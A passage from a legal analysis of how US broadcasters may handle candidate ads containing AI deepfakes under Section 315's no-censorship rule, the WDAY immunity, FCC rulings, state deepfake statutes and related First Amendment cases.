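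A station doesn't lose the immunity by selling the time willingly. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee considered this question in *Lamb v. Sutton* (1958), a year before the Supreme Court ruled. Pat Sutton, who was challenging Senator Estes Kefauver in the 1954 Democratic primary, held a 26½-hour "talkathon" on two Nashville broadcasters. He called Edward Lamb, a broadcaster who was not a candidate, a known Communist and said the FCC had revoked his licenses. A jury awarded Lamb $25,000 for the remark about the licenses.

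The judge set aside the verdicts against the stations. Lamb had argued that Section 315 had not compelled the broadcast, because the stations sold the time for their own purposes and sold Sutton more than Kefauver had. The judge held that the section applies to any broadcast by a candidate, whatever the station's motives. After *WDAY*, the Sixth Circuit affirmed in *Lamb v. Sutton* (1960) and endorsed his reasoning. Most candidate ads are ordinary sales that stations make willingly, so the immunity would give them little protection without this ruling.

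The immunity probably does not extend to a station that helps create the falsehood. The FCC's 1958 guidance, which Frankfurter quoted, referred to stations "not directly participating in the libel". WDAY kept its immunity even though its employees had filmed Townley and watched the result. But Section 315 does not require a station to write a candidate's script, or to have its production department generate a fake of the opponent for the candidate's ad. There seems to be no decision on whether a station that did so would be immune.

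#### The "germane" limit

In summarizing its ruling, the North Dakota Supreme Court said stations were immune for candidates' defamatory statements on the condition that the statements were "germane to the political issues" under discussion. Judge Morris, dissenting, would have limited that immunity further and left stations liable when a candidate defamed an innocent bystander. His example was a candidate who used his airtime to call a neighbor, John Doe, a thief.

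The US Supreme Court affirmed without repeating or rejecting the condition, which did not affect the outcome because Townley's accusation was plainly about the campaign. The condition probably did not survive, though, because it is hard to reconcile with Black's opinion. A station could apply it only by examining the speech and deciding which parts were relevant, and Black held that stations may not examine speeches for objectionable material. The *Lamb* court had already dismissed Nebraska's similar test as practically impossible to apply.

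A germaneness requirement would rarely matter for a deepfake of an opponent, since such an ad is clearly germane. It might matter if the fake showed a private person, such as a teacher confessing to something at a school the candidate wants to close. Even then, the victim would have difficulty holding the station liable, because neither the Farmers Union nor Lamb was a candidate and both lost to the stations.

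#### Claims other than defamation

The holding in *WDAY* covers only libel, the one claim in the case. A person depicted in a deepfake could bring other claims, since many states allow suits for showing someone in a false light or using their likeness without permission. Black's reasoning fits these claims well. He objected to "civil and perhaps criminal liability" for conduct that federal law requires, and these claims would impose such liability just as a libel claim would. His reasoning would also cover a state statute that fined a station for airing a candidate's deepfake.

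Federal claims are different, because preemption displaces state law and cannot resolve a conflict between two federal statutes. The Port Huron ruling expressly left open whether stations could block material that violated "any other federal law on broadcasts". If a campaign made its fake from a documentary without permission, the filmmaker's copyright claim would be federal, and *WDAY* does not decide whether the station would be liable.

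### Whether the immunity reaches deepfakes

No court appears to have decided whether the usual rules apply to candidate deepfakes, but broadcast lawyers generally assume they do. Brooks Pierce's *With Election Season in Full Swing, Many States Legislate on Deepfakes* (2024), for example, advises that a station must generally air a candidate's ad unmodified even if it knows the ad contains a deepfake.

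The argument that this immunity covers fabricated clips starts with the statute, which denies stations power over "the material broadcast". That phrase is not limited to spoken opinions or the candidate's own words, so it includes a fabricated clip. A station's knowledge that the clip is false makes no difference, since WDAY was immune even though it had told Townley before the broadcast that it thought his claims were false. Holding a station liable for a clip it may not remove is the result that Black called unconscionable.

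His practical worries apply too. "King James" mixes Talarico's real statements with altered wording and an invented setting. A station would have to work out what he meant in a 2021 debate about chromosomes to decide how misleading the ad is, which is no easier than judging truth or fair comment. When the FCC proposed disclosure of AI content, FIRE (2024), a free-speech organization, similarly warned of a dilemma for stations that must run candidates' ads unaltered. The Institute for Free Speech's *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* argued that the Act denies broadcasters any power to police the truth of candidate ads.

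The opposing argument is that a forgery differs from an accusation. Viewers who watched Townley could see who was accusing the Farmers Union and could discount the charge because it came from a rival, but someone who sees a convincing fake of Talarico thinks the evidence comes from Talarico. People also overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes, according to the law review note *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* (2025). Black described the purpose of Section 315 as "full and unrestricted discussion of political issues by legally qualified candidates", and it is hard to see how impersonating the other candidate serves that purpose. A forgery can also be easy to identify, since the sponsor may have labelled it or may admit it when asked.

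The difference between forged material and a candidate's own speech is a good argument for changing the statute, but a weak one for reading the present statute differently. Section 315 has no exception for forgeries, and Frankfurter and the other dissenters agreed with the majority that stations could not cut even conceded libel. The line is also hard to draw, because Townley could have held up a forged letter from the Farmers Union, and it would have been strange if WDAY could cut the letter but not what he said about it. Defamation law already covers invented speech, since the Supreme Court recognized in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that a fabricated quotation can defame the person supposedly quoted.

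Part of the answer follows closely from *WDAY*. A station may not remove a deepfake from a candidate ad for defaming the opponent, and if the opponent sues for defamation, the station should win. That suit would closely resemble the one over Townley's speech, because the claim is the same and only the technique has changed.

Other questions are unsettled. A court could accept that stations may not judge whether an ad is defamatory and still hold that refusing a proven forgery, whatever its message, is not censorship. Black's definition of censorship makes this unlikely, though he wrote it with accusations in mind. Only his reasoning supports extending the immunity to likeness and privacy claims, and the copyright question is entirely open.

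The immunity matters most once a station knows the footage is fake. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), decided five years after *WDAY*, public officials who sue for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts apply the same standard to candidates. A station that aired a fake unwittingly would have a good defence even without Section 315, but a complaint from the opponent with the original footage attached could defeat it. Without the immunity, a candidate could get most rival deepfakes, and probably some genuine clips, off the air by sending the station a convincing letter.

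### The sponsor stays liable

The immunity protects the station but not the candidate. The North Dakota court said the Farmers Union's remedy was against Townley, and the *Lamb* judge released the stations but let the $25,000 in verdicts against Sutton stand.

In some respects a deepfake's sponsor is easier to sue than Townley was. The candidate has appeared on screen to approve the ad, so authorship is not in doubt, and a campaign that ordered a fake speech knows nobody gave it. The opponent would still have to show that the fake materially changed the meaning of his or her actual words. In a suit over "King James", Paxton would presumably argue, as his supporters already have, that Talarico said these things at one time or another.

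A person who wins damages from a candidate may also be unable to collect them. Reinke pointed out that an insolvent candidate can defame freely and leave the victim nothing to recover. A campaign committee may well have spent everything by election day. Helm called the remedy against the speaker "woefully inadequate" in many situations.

Damages also cannot undo the effect on the vote. Sutton made his remarks about Lamb in July 1954, three weeks before the primary, but the judge did not uphold the award against him until July 1958.

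## What a station may do with a protected ad

A station that thinks a candidate's ad is fake can do far less before it airs than it could with a third-party ad, and a lawsuit against the sponsor comes too late to affect the vote. The FCC and the courts have treated steps as mild as pressing a candidate to revise an ad or running it after midnight as censorship. A station has more freedom in its own news programs and in choosing which state and local races to sell time in.

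### Refusing, editing and asking for changes

A station may not refuse a protected ad because of its content, however repellent. In 1972 J. B. Stoner, a white supremacist lawyer, ran for the US Senate in Georgia. His commercials on two Atlanta stations called him the only candidate for white people and repeated a racial slur. Webb's *Freedom for All?* describes how Atlanta's mayor urged stations not to air them. The Atlanta NAACP asked the FCC to confirm that stations could refuse.

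The FCC would not let stations drop Stoner's ad. *Abortion on the Air* (Rivera-Sanchez and Gates, 1994) reports that the NAACP said stations had received bomb threats, but the FCC found no evidence of any. The FCC added that if threats justified dropping an ad, anyone could silence a candidate by threatening violence. Louis Stokes, a Black congressman from Ohio, objected that Stoner could say anything he could pay for while Black organizations struggled to get news coverage (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Stokes Assails FCC Ruling Allowing Racist Political Ads*). Similarly, the target of a paid deepfake has to buy time to answer it.

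A station can still refuse a buyer who is not a legally qualified candidate. In February 2012 the FCC's Media Bureau rejected a complaint by Randall Terry, an anti-abortion activist seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. A Chicago station had declined to sell him time during the Super Bowl for an ad showing aborted fetuses. The bureau found that he had not shown he was running a genuine campaign in Illinois. It also held that even a qualified candidate has no right to a spot in a particular program. Lerman Senter explains that a once-a-year event may have too few spots for every eligible candidate, and that the station has no equivalent broadcast in which to offer rivals equal opportunities.

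The Terry ruling rested on whether he was a real candidate and on the scarcity of Super Bowl time, so it gives a station no authority to refuse a real candidate's deepfake. A station can also rarely refuse because it is outside the state where the candidate qualified. The FCC required a Washington, D.C., station to give access to a presidential candidate who had qualified in West Virginia, because the station's signal reached 3% of that state's population.

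A station also may not edit a protected ad, even to remove a libel, as *WDAY* settled. The ban covers everything in the spot, not just the candidate's own words, so the fake Talarico's lines in "King James" have the same protection as Paxton's closing approval. A station may, however, insert a missing statement of who paid for the ad, even if this obscures part of the candidate's message.

Asking a candidate to change an ad is risky because the FCC considers whether the request pressures the candidate. In a 1980 case, the radio station WPAM had refused a candidate's potentially defamatory ad, then offered to run it "as is" but warned the committee paying for it about a later lawsuit. The candidate rewrote the ad. The FCC called the station's conduct censorship and warned stations against coercing revisions "by threat of litigation or otherwise". The FCC had ruled in 1972, in *D.J. Leary*,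 that a station may not make a candidate promise to cover its legal costs, since this could discourage the candidate from speaking.

The FCC was more lenient with NBC Radio in 1980. Barry Commoner, the Citizens Party's presidential candidate, submitted an ad that opened with "bullshit". NBC staff rejected it and urged changes until the network's lawyers intervened and the ad ran. The FCC found no violation but said the staff had been "clearly in error".

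These rulings leave room for factual questions. A station needs to know who is paying, and it can probably ask whether the ad contains AI-generated footage, provided it makes clear that the answer won't affect whether the ad runs. Putting the question on a form that every campaign fills in is safer still. Lerman Senter also tells stations to state, in the sales policies they give candidates, that all candidates must comply with federal, state and local disclosure laws. That reminds campaigns of any AI-labelling law without singling out an ad, but it doesn't mean the station could reject a candidate ad that lacks the label.

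### Moving the ad to another hour

Daniel Becker, a Republican candidate for Congress in Georgia, ran ads in 1992 that showed aborted fetuses. WAGA-TV in Atlanta aired one just before 8 p.m. on July 19 and got many complaints. The station's owner asked the FCC whether it could "channel" such ads, meaning move them to hours when few children watch.

The station's main argument was that the ads were indecent. A federal criminal statute prohibits obscene, indecent or profane language on the air. The FCC defines indecent material as patently offensive depictions or descriptions of sexual or excretory organs or activities, and permits it only during a late-night "safe harbor", now 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. WAGA argued that fetal tissue counted as excretory. FCC staff disagreed in August, and said that restricting a non-indecent ad to the safe harbor would violate the reasonable access rule.

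In October Becker asked WAGA for half an hour on the Sunday before the election, right after an Atlanta Falcons game, to air a film that included about four minutes of graphic footage of an abortion. WAGA sued. In *Gillett Communications v. Becker* (1992), Judge Robert Hall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia watched the tape and heard two psychiatrists testify that it would harm children. He found the film indecent and ordered that Becker could not require the station to air it except between midnight and 6 a.m. He reasoned that the indecency law was an exception to candidates' rights and that Becker could still reach voters late at night.

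The FCC went further in November 1994, ruling that stations could move graphic abortion ads that were not indecent if the stations reasonably and in good faith thought the images might harm children. Stations still could not refuse the ads, which had drawn thousands of complaints over two years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC says anti-abortion ads can be moved, but must be shown* (1994).

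The D.C. Circuit threw out that ruling in *Becker v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). The judges thought a station could not keep an ad away from large numbers of children and still give the candidate the biggest audiences. Moving the ad to a later hour could also keep a candidate from reaching particular voters, such as early-shift factory workers who go to bed before it airs. And because the FCC's test relied on the station's judgment, nobody could tell whether a station had objected to the pictures or to the message.

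The court also found that channeling an ad to late hours was censorship even though the ad would run uncut, because a candidate might tone down strong images to avoid a late slot and keep the audience. If the station put one candidate's ads late and the rival's in prime time, it would deny the first candidate equal opportunities. If it put both candidates' ads late, it would deny the rival reasonable access.

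The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that lawyers expected the decision to clear the way for graphic ads on subjects such as the death penalty and gun control. The decision almost certainly also bars a station from moving a deepfake ad to 3 a.m. Whether footage is fake is a more objective question than whether it harms children, but the objections about lost audiences and self-censorship would apply even if the station's judgment were perfect. The FCC also lost at a time when courts still deferred to it, so it would have a harder time defending the same reading now.

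Stations keep some control over when protected ads run, as long as they ignore the ads' content. They may weigh program disruption, the number of candidates in a race and the time a candidate has already bought. They may also keep all political ads out of their newscasts. This helps against deepfakes, because a fake clip of a senator is probably most convincing between two real news reports. The ban must cover every candidate, though, whatever their ads contain.

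### Federal crimes and false alerts

Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* says a station may reject a candidate's ad for its content only in "extreme circumstances." It lists ads that would themselves violate federal criminal law and, as a possibility, ads that contain a false emergency alert.

The FCC worked out its position on criminal ads in the 1980s, when Larry Flynt, the creator of *Hustler* magazine, launched a campaign for president and promised ads containing hard-core pornography. FCC staff concluded in a January 1984 memo that a station could refuse a candidate who intended to use obscene or indecent language. The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, told a congressman the same thing that month. According to Reed-Huff's *Political Advertisements in the Era of Fleeting Indecent Images and Utterances* (2012), the FCC was ready to rule that stations could reject Flynt's ads,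 but he never requested airtime and the FCC never issued the ruling.

The argument for the exception is that Congress cannot have meant to punish stations both for airing an ad and for refusing it. Section 312 allows the FCC to revoke a license for airing obscene or indecent material and also for denying a federal candidate reasonable access. If both provisions applied to Flynt's ads, a station could lose its license either way. The FCC staff avoided this by treating the criminal law as an exception to candidates' rights.

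This answer is sensible, but it has little authority behind it beyond the memo, the letter, and an order Judge Hall issued two days after WAGA filed suit. The FCC had said the opposite in 1978. When Julian Bond of the NAACP asked it to declare Stoner's slur obscene, it replied that even if the word were obscene or indecent, Section 315 would prevent the FCC from stopping a candidate who used it. The D.C. Circuit did not settle the conflict, because Becker's case concerned material that was not indecent.

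In *WDAY* the Supreme Court freed stations from liability instead of letting them censor, and a court could do the same for indecent ads. Rivera-Sanchez and Gates thought the reasoning of *WDAY* carried over, because a station has to judge an ad's content before it can call the ad indecent. Reed-Huff also favored immunity. The station would then have to air the ad, and the government could not punish it for doing so. No station has faced a penalty for an indecent candidate ad, so nobody has had to choose between immunity and letting stations censor.

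Even if the exception is sound, it is narrow. It covers only federal crimes. Federal law preempts state law on this point, so a state statute that makes a deepfake a misdemeanor gives a station no right to refuse a candidate's ad. The exception also applies only if airing the ad is itself the crime, not if the campaign merely broke a law while making it.

### Whether a deepfake could qualify

Most deepfakes would not violate federal criminal law. An invented speech may be defamatory, but defamation is not a federal crime. Federal election law does forbid candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate, and prosecutors can bring charges for willful violations. The Federal Election Commission said in 2024 that this ban applies whatever technology the campaign uses. But "King James" ends with Paxton approving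 the message, so viewers learn whose ad it is. A candidate ad that properly identifies its sponsor will usually fall outside the ban for the same reason.

#### A false voting date

Suppose an ad shows a fake James Talarico telling his supporters to vote on Wednesday, the day after the election. A station would have one of the stronger cases for refusing it, because the lie could keep people from voting and the date is easy to check. The legal basis for refusing it is still uncertain. The closest general federal law prohibits conspiring to deprive people of their rights. Prosecutors used it against Douglass Mackey, who posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because the government had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

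A campaign that planned such an ad with its consultants might be easier to convict, since the planning would leave evidence of an agreement, but the station probably wouldn't know about the planning when the ad arrived. WAGA's approach in 1992 is the best precedent. It went to federal court, and the judge held a hearing the next day and ruled the day after that. A station could also announce the correct date in its own programming without anyone's permission.

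#### A sexually explicit fake

The Flynt exception may not cover a sexually explicit fake of an opponent, because material is legally obscene only if, among other things, the whole work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A campaign would argue that its ad had political value, though a few seconds of the candidate stating approval at the end of a pornographic clip might not persuade a court.

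An explicit fake is more likely to be indecent than obscene. Judge Hall's order would support moving such an ad to the safe harbor, but he did not let WAGA refuse the film. The 1984 memo went further and discussed refusing access. Lerman Senter is more cautious than both and advises stations that they may not move a candidate's ad to the safe harbor even if they believe it is indecent. A station would be wise to get a court order before moving or refusing such an ad.

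Suggestive ads are easier to classify. In 2006 the National Republican Congressional Committee ran an ad in New York in which Michael Arcuri, a Democratic candidate, appeared to look toward a superimposed dancer and lick his lips. Reed-Huff did not think the ad met the FCC's definition of indecency. A station could have refused it anyway because a party committee, not a candidate, paid for it. If a candidate had bought an AI version, a station would have had to air it at the hour the candidate bought.

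The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish certain intimate forgeries of real people without their consent. The offense requires the use of an "interactive computer service", a term that fits a station's website much better than its broadcasts. A station that received an explicit fake could therefore have a clear reason to keep it off its website but still be unsure about airing it.

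#### A false alert

The Emergency Alert System interrupts programs with warnings of tornadoes and other dangers. FCC rules prohibit airing its tones, or simulations of them, except in a real emergency or an authorized test. The FCC can punish a network for airing the tones even if an advertiser put them in the ad. In 2014, it fined three media companies a total of about $1.9 million over a film trailer that used them.

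This exception for alert tones is uncertain because an FCC rule cannot override Section 315. The argument for it is that the tones are a signal, not part of a political argument. They can set off automated equipment at other stations, and people who hear false ones may stop responding to real ones. Removing them also leaves the candidate's message intact. This suggests that if a deepfake showed an opponent declaring a false emergency over alert tones, the station would have a good case for removing the tones but a much weaker one for removing the footage of the opponent.

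#### Incitement

The FCC's ruling on Stoner also left open whether a station could refuse an ad that posed a "clear and present danger" of imminent violence. The ruling noted that his ads contained no direct incitement. A fake in which an opponent urges supporters to attack polling places would contain words of incitement, though the sponsor's purpose would be to discredit the opponent. A station would need evidence that violence was likely and imminent, and the FCC would be slow to accept anonymous calls as evidence because of its concern about rewarding threats.

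### Adding an "AI-generated" notice

A notice that an ad contains a deepfake is the most promising response, because it informs viewers and lets the candidate's ad run uncut. Neither the FCC nor a court appears to have decided whether a station may add such a notice on its own initiative.

The law firm Lerman Senter advises that a station may announce before a spot that it is a paid political ad that the station is "required to carry" by federal law. If it does, it must run the same announcement before every candidate's ads for that office. The firm says the station may also warn parents that an ad may be unsuitable for children, and needs to do so only for ads that raise that concern. Neither notice addresses whether the ad is true.

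An "AI-generated" notice does not fit either model well. If the station put it on every ad in the race, it would be false for ads with no AI content. To make it true of every ad, the station would have to weaken it to something like "political ads may contain AI-generated images." This notice is probably safe if the station uses it for the whole race, because nobody has to examine any ad before adding it. But it doesn't tell viewers which ad is fake, and it casts a little doubt on genuine footage.

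#### Labelling only the ads that contain AI

The best argument for a specific label is that it keeps nothing from the public, so it falls outside Justice Black's definition of censorship in *WDAY*. Stations already add sponsorship statements to candidates' ads and choose which ads get a warning for parents. The FCC's 2024 disclosure proposal also suggests the agency did not think every announcement about AI content was forbidden.

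The later rulings weaken the first part of this argument. WPAM had offered to run the ad unchanged, the indemnity agreement in *Leary* would not have removed any words, and Becker's film would have run in full. The FCC or a court still found a violation each time, because the station's conduct could push a candidate to say something different. *Leary* extended the ban to "any interference, direct or indirect" with a candidate's expression. A campaign that knew a station would announce "this video is AI-generated" might well drop the video, as some people who favor labels hope.

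The comparisons with other notices are also imperfect. Federal law requires the sponsorship statement on every political ad. The warning for parents does depend on content, but it doesn't undermine what the candidate is saying. A station that labeled "King James" would be telling viewers not to trust the main thing the ad shows them. The FCC's proposal would have imposed one federal rule on all stations, whereas here each station would decide for itself which candidates to label.

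So a specific label is defensible but risky, and much depends on how the station writes and applies it. The safest version states only how the campaign made the ad, runs before or after it, and follows a written policy that covers every candidate in the race. It helps if the campaign has confirmed that it used AI, because the station is then repeating a fact instead of making its own finding. If the label uses words such as "fake" or "deceptive", the station is judging the message. A label across the picture is worse than one beside the ad because it changes the material the candidate supplied.

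#### Labelling only one candidate's ads

A station that labels Paxton's AI ads but not Talarico's has little defense. The equal opportunities rule forbids discrimination between competing candidates, and the D.C. Circuit thought that treating ads differently because of their content violated it.

The answer is less clear when a station applies the same policy to both sides and only one of them uses AI. The label then follows from the candidate's choice, much as the warning for parents would follow from a choice to show graphic images. But the station has to decide which uses of AI need a label. If Talarico runs real footage against an AI-generated skyline, a policy covering any use of AI would put the same label on his ad as on a forged sermon. A policy covering only realistic depictions of real people would avoid this, but the station would have to examine each ad much more carefully, which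 brings it closer to making the judgments that *WDAY* took away from stations.

#### Labelling the wrong ad

A station misled by a complaint or a detection tool might announce that a candidate's ad is AI-generated when it contains a genuine recording of an opponent. The candidate would then have paid for an ad that the station told viewers not to believe. A court could not correct the mistake before the vote, a problem Justice Black raised in *WDAY* about stations wrongly cutting candidates' remarks.

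Broadcaster immunity probably would not protect the station, because it covers the candidate's material and the label is the station's own statement. Saying that a campaign passed off a forgery could be defamatory. Under the *Sullivan* standard, an honest mistake would usually be a good defense, but a weaker one if the campaign sent the original recording and the station left the label on. A station that labels ads therefore takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by running them unlabeled.

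Missing a fake can also mislead viewers, because once they are used to seeing labels, they may take an unlabelled ad for a genuine one. A station that cannot check every ad would do better with a general notice.

### Reporting on the ad

Without altering a protected ad, a station may use its news programs to report that the footage is fake, show the opponent's real words, and explain why the ad is still running.

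In *No, media cannot censor candidate campaign ads*, Arizona's 12 News responded to viewers who had asked why it was running a Senate candidate's controversial ads. "We don't have a choice," the station said. That was correct for a Senate race, but a station running a state legislator's ad could not honestly give the same answer, because it could have declined to sell time in that race.

Telling viewers that the law requires a station to air an ad may not calm them much. In the *Gillett* case, WAGA presented testimony that doing so had not reduced people's disapproval of Becker's first ad. A news report on a deepfake can still tell people that the opponent never said the words, which is more useful than defending the station. But the report may reach fewer people than the ad. Someone who sees the ad during a football game may never watch the evening news, and the campaign can pay to repeat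 the ad while the newsroom may cover it only once.

A station might try to close that gap by running a fact-check right after every airing of the ad, but this would look more like a specific label than news and would carry similar legal risks. A regular election segment that examines ads from both sides is easier to defend.

### Declining to sell time in state and local races

A station has the most freedom before it sells any time in a state or local race. It may sell time for some of these races and not others, for example to candidates for governor but not attorney general. It may also keep state and local candidates out of certain parts of the day, or cap the number of spots each may buy, provided it treats all candidates for the same office equally. A cap is useful because it limits how often a deepfake can run without requiring the station to look at the ad. Stations may not set such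 limits in advance for federal candidates.

A station may sell time in one party's primary and not the other's, because candidates seeking different parties' nominations are not yet running for the same office. Selling time in a primary also does not commit the station to selling time in the general election.

A station will find it harder to stop selling ads in a race once it has started. If it has run ads for Vikki Goodwin, Dan Patrick can request comparable time, and the station must accept the ad he supplies, even if it contains a fake Goodwin. If his fake runs first and the station then stops selling, she can still claim time to reply. There seems to be no ruling on whether a station may stop selling because it has just seen a deepfake, but doing so would invite accusations of using its sales policy to censor. A station is much safer if it decides whether to sell ads in a race before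 the first order arrives.

Closing a race to candidate ads can also hurt the candidates a station might hope to protect. A little-known challenger can no longer advertise on the station, but a super PAC can still buy time there to attack her if the station accepts its ad.

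## Checking state deepfake laws

A station also has to check the law of every state it serves. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of them require disclosure. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit some deepfakes even if they are labeled as AI-generated.

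Other lists sort the states differently. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 but puts Oregon among the outright bans. *AI in Political Advertising* (2024), by the lawyers Petro, Bartlett and Brouckaert, lists Oregon as a disclosure state and Alabama and Mississippi as bans. Some of the disagreement probably comes from statutes that ban deepfakes but exempt labeled ones. A station should read the statute itself before relying on a list.

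It should also check the date of any summary it uses. California and Texas passed the first of these laws in 2019, but most states acted in 2024 or later. *Tracker*, a list of bills kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, shows that Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana enacted theirs between March and June 2026.

### What a carrier should look for

#### Who is liable

Some laws apply only to the people behind the ad, while others apply to anyone who distributes it. The operative terms of four statutes show the range.

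Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, a person commits an offense if, "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election," the person both "creates a deep fake video" and gets it published or distributed in the 30 days before the vote. A station that only airs the video does not commit the offense, because it did not create the video.

Wisconsin requires a label but exempts carriers. The statute, as quoted by Brooks Pierce, puts no liability on "a broadcaster or other host or carrier of a video or audio communication" unless that carrier is "a committee responsible for the communication." The exemption covers third-party ads as well as candidate ads.

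New Mexico exempts a broadcaster paid to run the ad only if the broadcaster has its own disclosure policy and has given it to everyone who runs ads on the station. The policy must require that deepfakes be labeled "in a clear and conspicuous manner" as "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence."

Hawaii's Act 191, which a federal judge struck down in January, had the broadest prohibition of the four. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the act, which made it illegal to "recklessly distribute" deceptive media with "reckless disregard" for the risk of "harming the reputation or electoral prospects" of a candidate. A ban on distribution covers stations unless another clause exempts them.

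Other states fall in between. Mississippi exempts a station that is paid to air the material, which covers nearly every political ad. Florida has no exemption for broadcasters, but its law may apply only to whoever pays for, sponsors or approves the ad. Indiana allows a suit against a distributor only if the distributor removes the required disclosure, so a station there could be sued if it cuts the disclosure while trimming a third-party ad to fit a slot.

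The statutes also differ on who can sue. In most states, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad. California let any recipient sue, and in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

#### When the law applies

Many of the laws apply only near an election. Texas has a 30-day window, and Colorado's starts 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. The most common window is 90 days. Hawaii's window ran from the first working day of February in an election year until the general election. When Petro and his coauthors surveyed the laws in 2024, seven states, including New York, Florida and Wisconsin, required disclosure all year.

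Montana's deepfake law shows why a station needs the exact wording. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the period the law covers as the 60 days before an election, while HLLI, the legal group that challenged the law, describes it as the 60 days before voting begins. HLLI's period starts weeks earlier if voters get their ballots by mail. A station that has to choose should use the earlier date.

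The relevant date is usually when the ad runs, not when the campaign made it. A third-party ad that can lawfully run without a label in August may therefore need one in September, partway through the same order.

#### What the distributor must know

Stations often can't tell whether an ad contains a deepfake, so most states limit their liability. Broadcast Law Blog explains that some states hold a distributor liable only if it knew about the deepfake. According to MultiState, others penalize a distributor that knew or should have known.

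Maryland's 2026 law covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly creates, uses or spreads a deepfake to produce materially false information, and who intends a result such as influencing how someone votes. The law would be hard to apply to an ordinary sale of airtime, but the penalty of up to five years in prison is a reason for a Maryland station to get legal advice.

New York requires more of stations. Brooks Pierce read its 2024 law as excusing a broadcaster that makes a good-faith effort to establish that the footage is not a deepfake. The firm objected that the statute does not define "good faith" and that stations have little time to investigate. Under any of these standards, a station's legal position gets worse once the person depicted sends it the original recording.

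#### Whether candidate ads are exempt

Most of the states exempt broadcasters and others bound by the no-censorship rule when they run candidate ads, and Idaho and Alabama do so expressly. In New York, some or all of the carrier exemptions apply only if the station has told all advertisers in a written policy that political ads using AI must comply with state law.

A New York station should adopt such a policy. It may reject a super PAC's unlabelled deepfake for breaking the policy, but it can only remind candidates of the policy, because rejecting a candidate's ad would be censorship. If the station forgot to issue the policy and then aired a candidate's deepfake, it would lose the state exemption but could still rely on federal law.

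A state exemption that refers to Section 315 covers only what Section 315 covers. It doesn't protect the copy of the ad on the station's website. It may not protect a party's coordinated ad either, since the courts have not settled whether that counts as a candidate's "use." Idaho's exemption, for example, covers ads that a station must transmit under Section 315, so it would not apply if a court later held that the station could have refused the party's ad. The station can avoid this problem by getting the party to add the state's label before the ad runs.

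#### Whether campaigns comply

Stations can't rely on these laws to keep unlabelled deepfakes from reaching them. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Their list had 12,977 candidates, though not all had a website or account to study. Campaigns that used AI often did not disclose it. Overall, candidates in states with deepfake laws did not produce measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere. The study found a modest difference in federal races but none in state and municipal races, where state law has the clearest authority.

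The study is a limited test of the laws because it counted all detectable AI content, while most of the laws cover only deceptive content. A campaign can use AI to write its policy page without breaking any rule. Still, the study offers no sign that the laws have made campaigns more cautious about AI in general.

### Why a state cannot punish a station for a candidate's ad

Suppose a state made it a crime to broadcast an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate in the last 60 days of a campaign, and did not exempt stations. A station there has sold time in the race for governor, and one nominee's campaign sends it an unlabelled ad with a deepfake of the other nominee taking a bribe.

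The no-censorship rule forbids the station to refuse the spot or cut the fake scene. Threatening to reject the ad unless the campaign adds a label is another way of refusing it. But if the station airs the spot as supplied, it commits the state crime. Because it cannot obey both laws, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and a court would hold that Section 315 preempts the state law as applied to this broadcast.

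In *WDAY*, Justice Black rejected an argument similar to one the state might make here, that the station brought this on itself because it did not have to sell time in a race for governor. Justice Frankfurter argued in dissent that a station could air a libel and pay the damages. That argument is much weaker when the state makes the broadcast a crime, because the state has then forbidden what federal law requires, whereas a business can treat damages as a cost.

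A state law that only required the station to add its own label would be a closer case. It is unsettled whether Section 315 allows a station to put a neutral "AI-generated" notice beside a candidate's ad. If it does, the station could comply with both laws. But the station would have to examine each candidate's ad to decide whether the label applied, and the Court in *WDAY* wanted to spare stations that kind of judgment. The state would probably lose, though less certainly than if it had banned the broadcast.

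Brooks Pierce noted in 2024 that several state deepfake laws could be read to cover broadcasters and had no exception for candidate ads. Section 315 overrides those laws only where they would penalize a covered carrier for airing a candidate's use. The state can still prosecute the campaign.

In federal races the campaign may have a different defense, because federal campaign finance law has its own clause overriding state rules on federal elections. It is unclear how far that clause affects AI labels. Some states avoid the question. Louisiana's 2026 law, for example, does not cover candidates for federal office. Petro and colleagues were unsure whether states could enforce their deepfake laws even against the super PACs that advertise in federal races.

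#### Third-party ads

The conflict does not arise if a super PAC buys the same spot. The station may refuse the ad, ask for a label or insert one, so it can obey the state law without violating Section 315. Petro and his coauthors therefore advise broadcasters to check whether a state requires them to edit the disclosure into a third-party ad. States like Wisconsin do not, but in a state that punishes every distributor, a station that airs the ad unlabelled could be liable.

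Labelling a super PAC's deepfake doesn't protect the station from a defamation suit. The station can challenge the labelling law under the First Amendment, and courts have already ruled against several such laws on that ground.

### The First Amendment rulings

By November 2026 federal courts had ruled on four states' laws. None of the plaintiffs was a broadcaster.

| Law | Ruling | Whom it protects |
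|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Unconstitutional; permanent injunction, August 2025 | Christopher Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Unconstitutional; judgment for the challengers, January 2026 | The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who sued |
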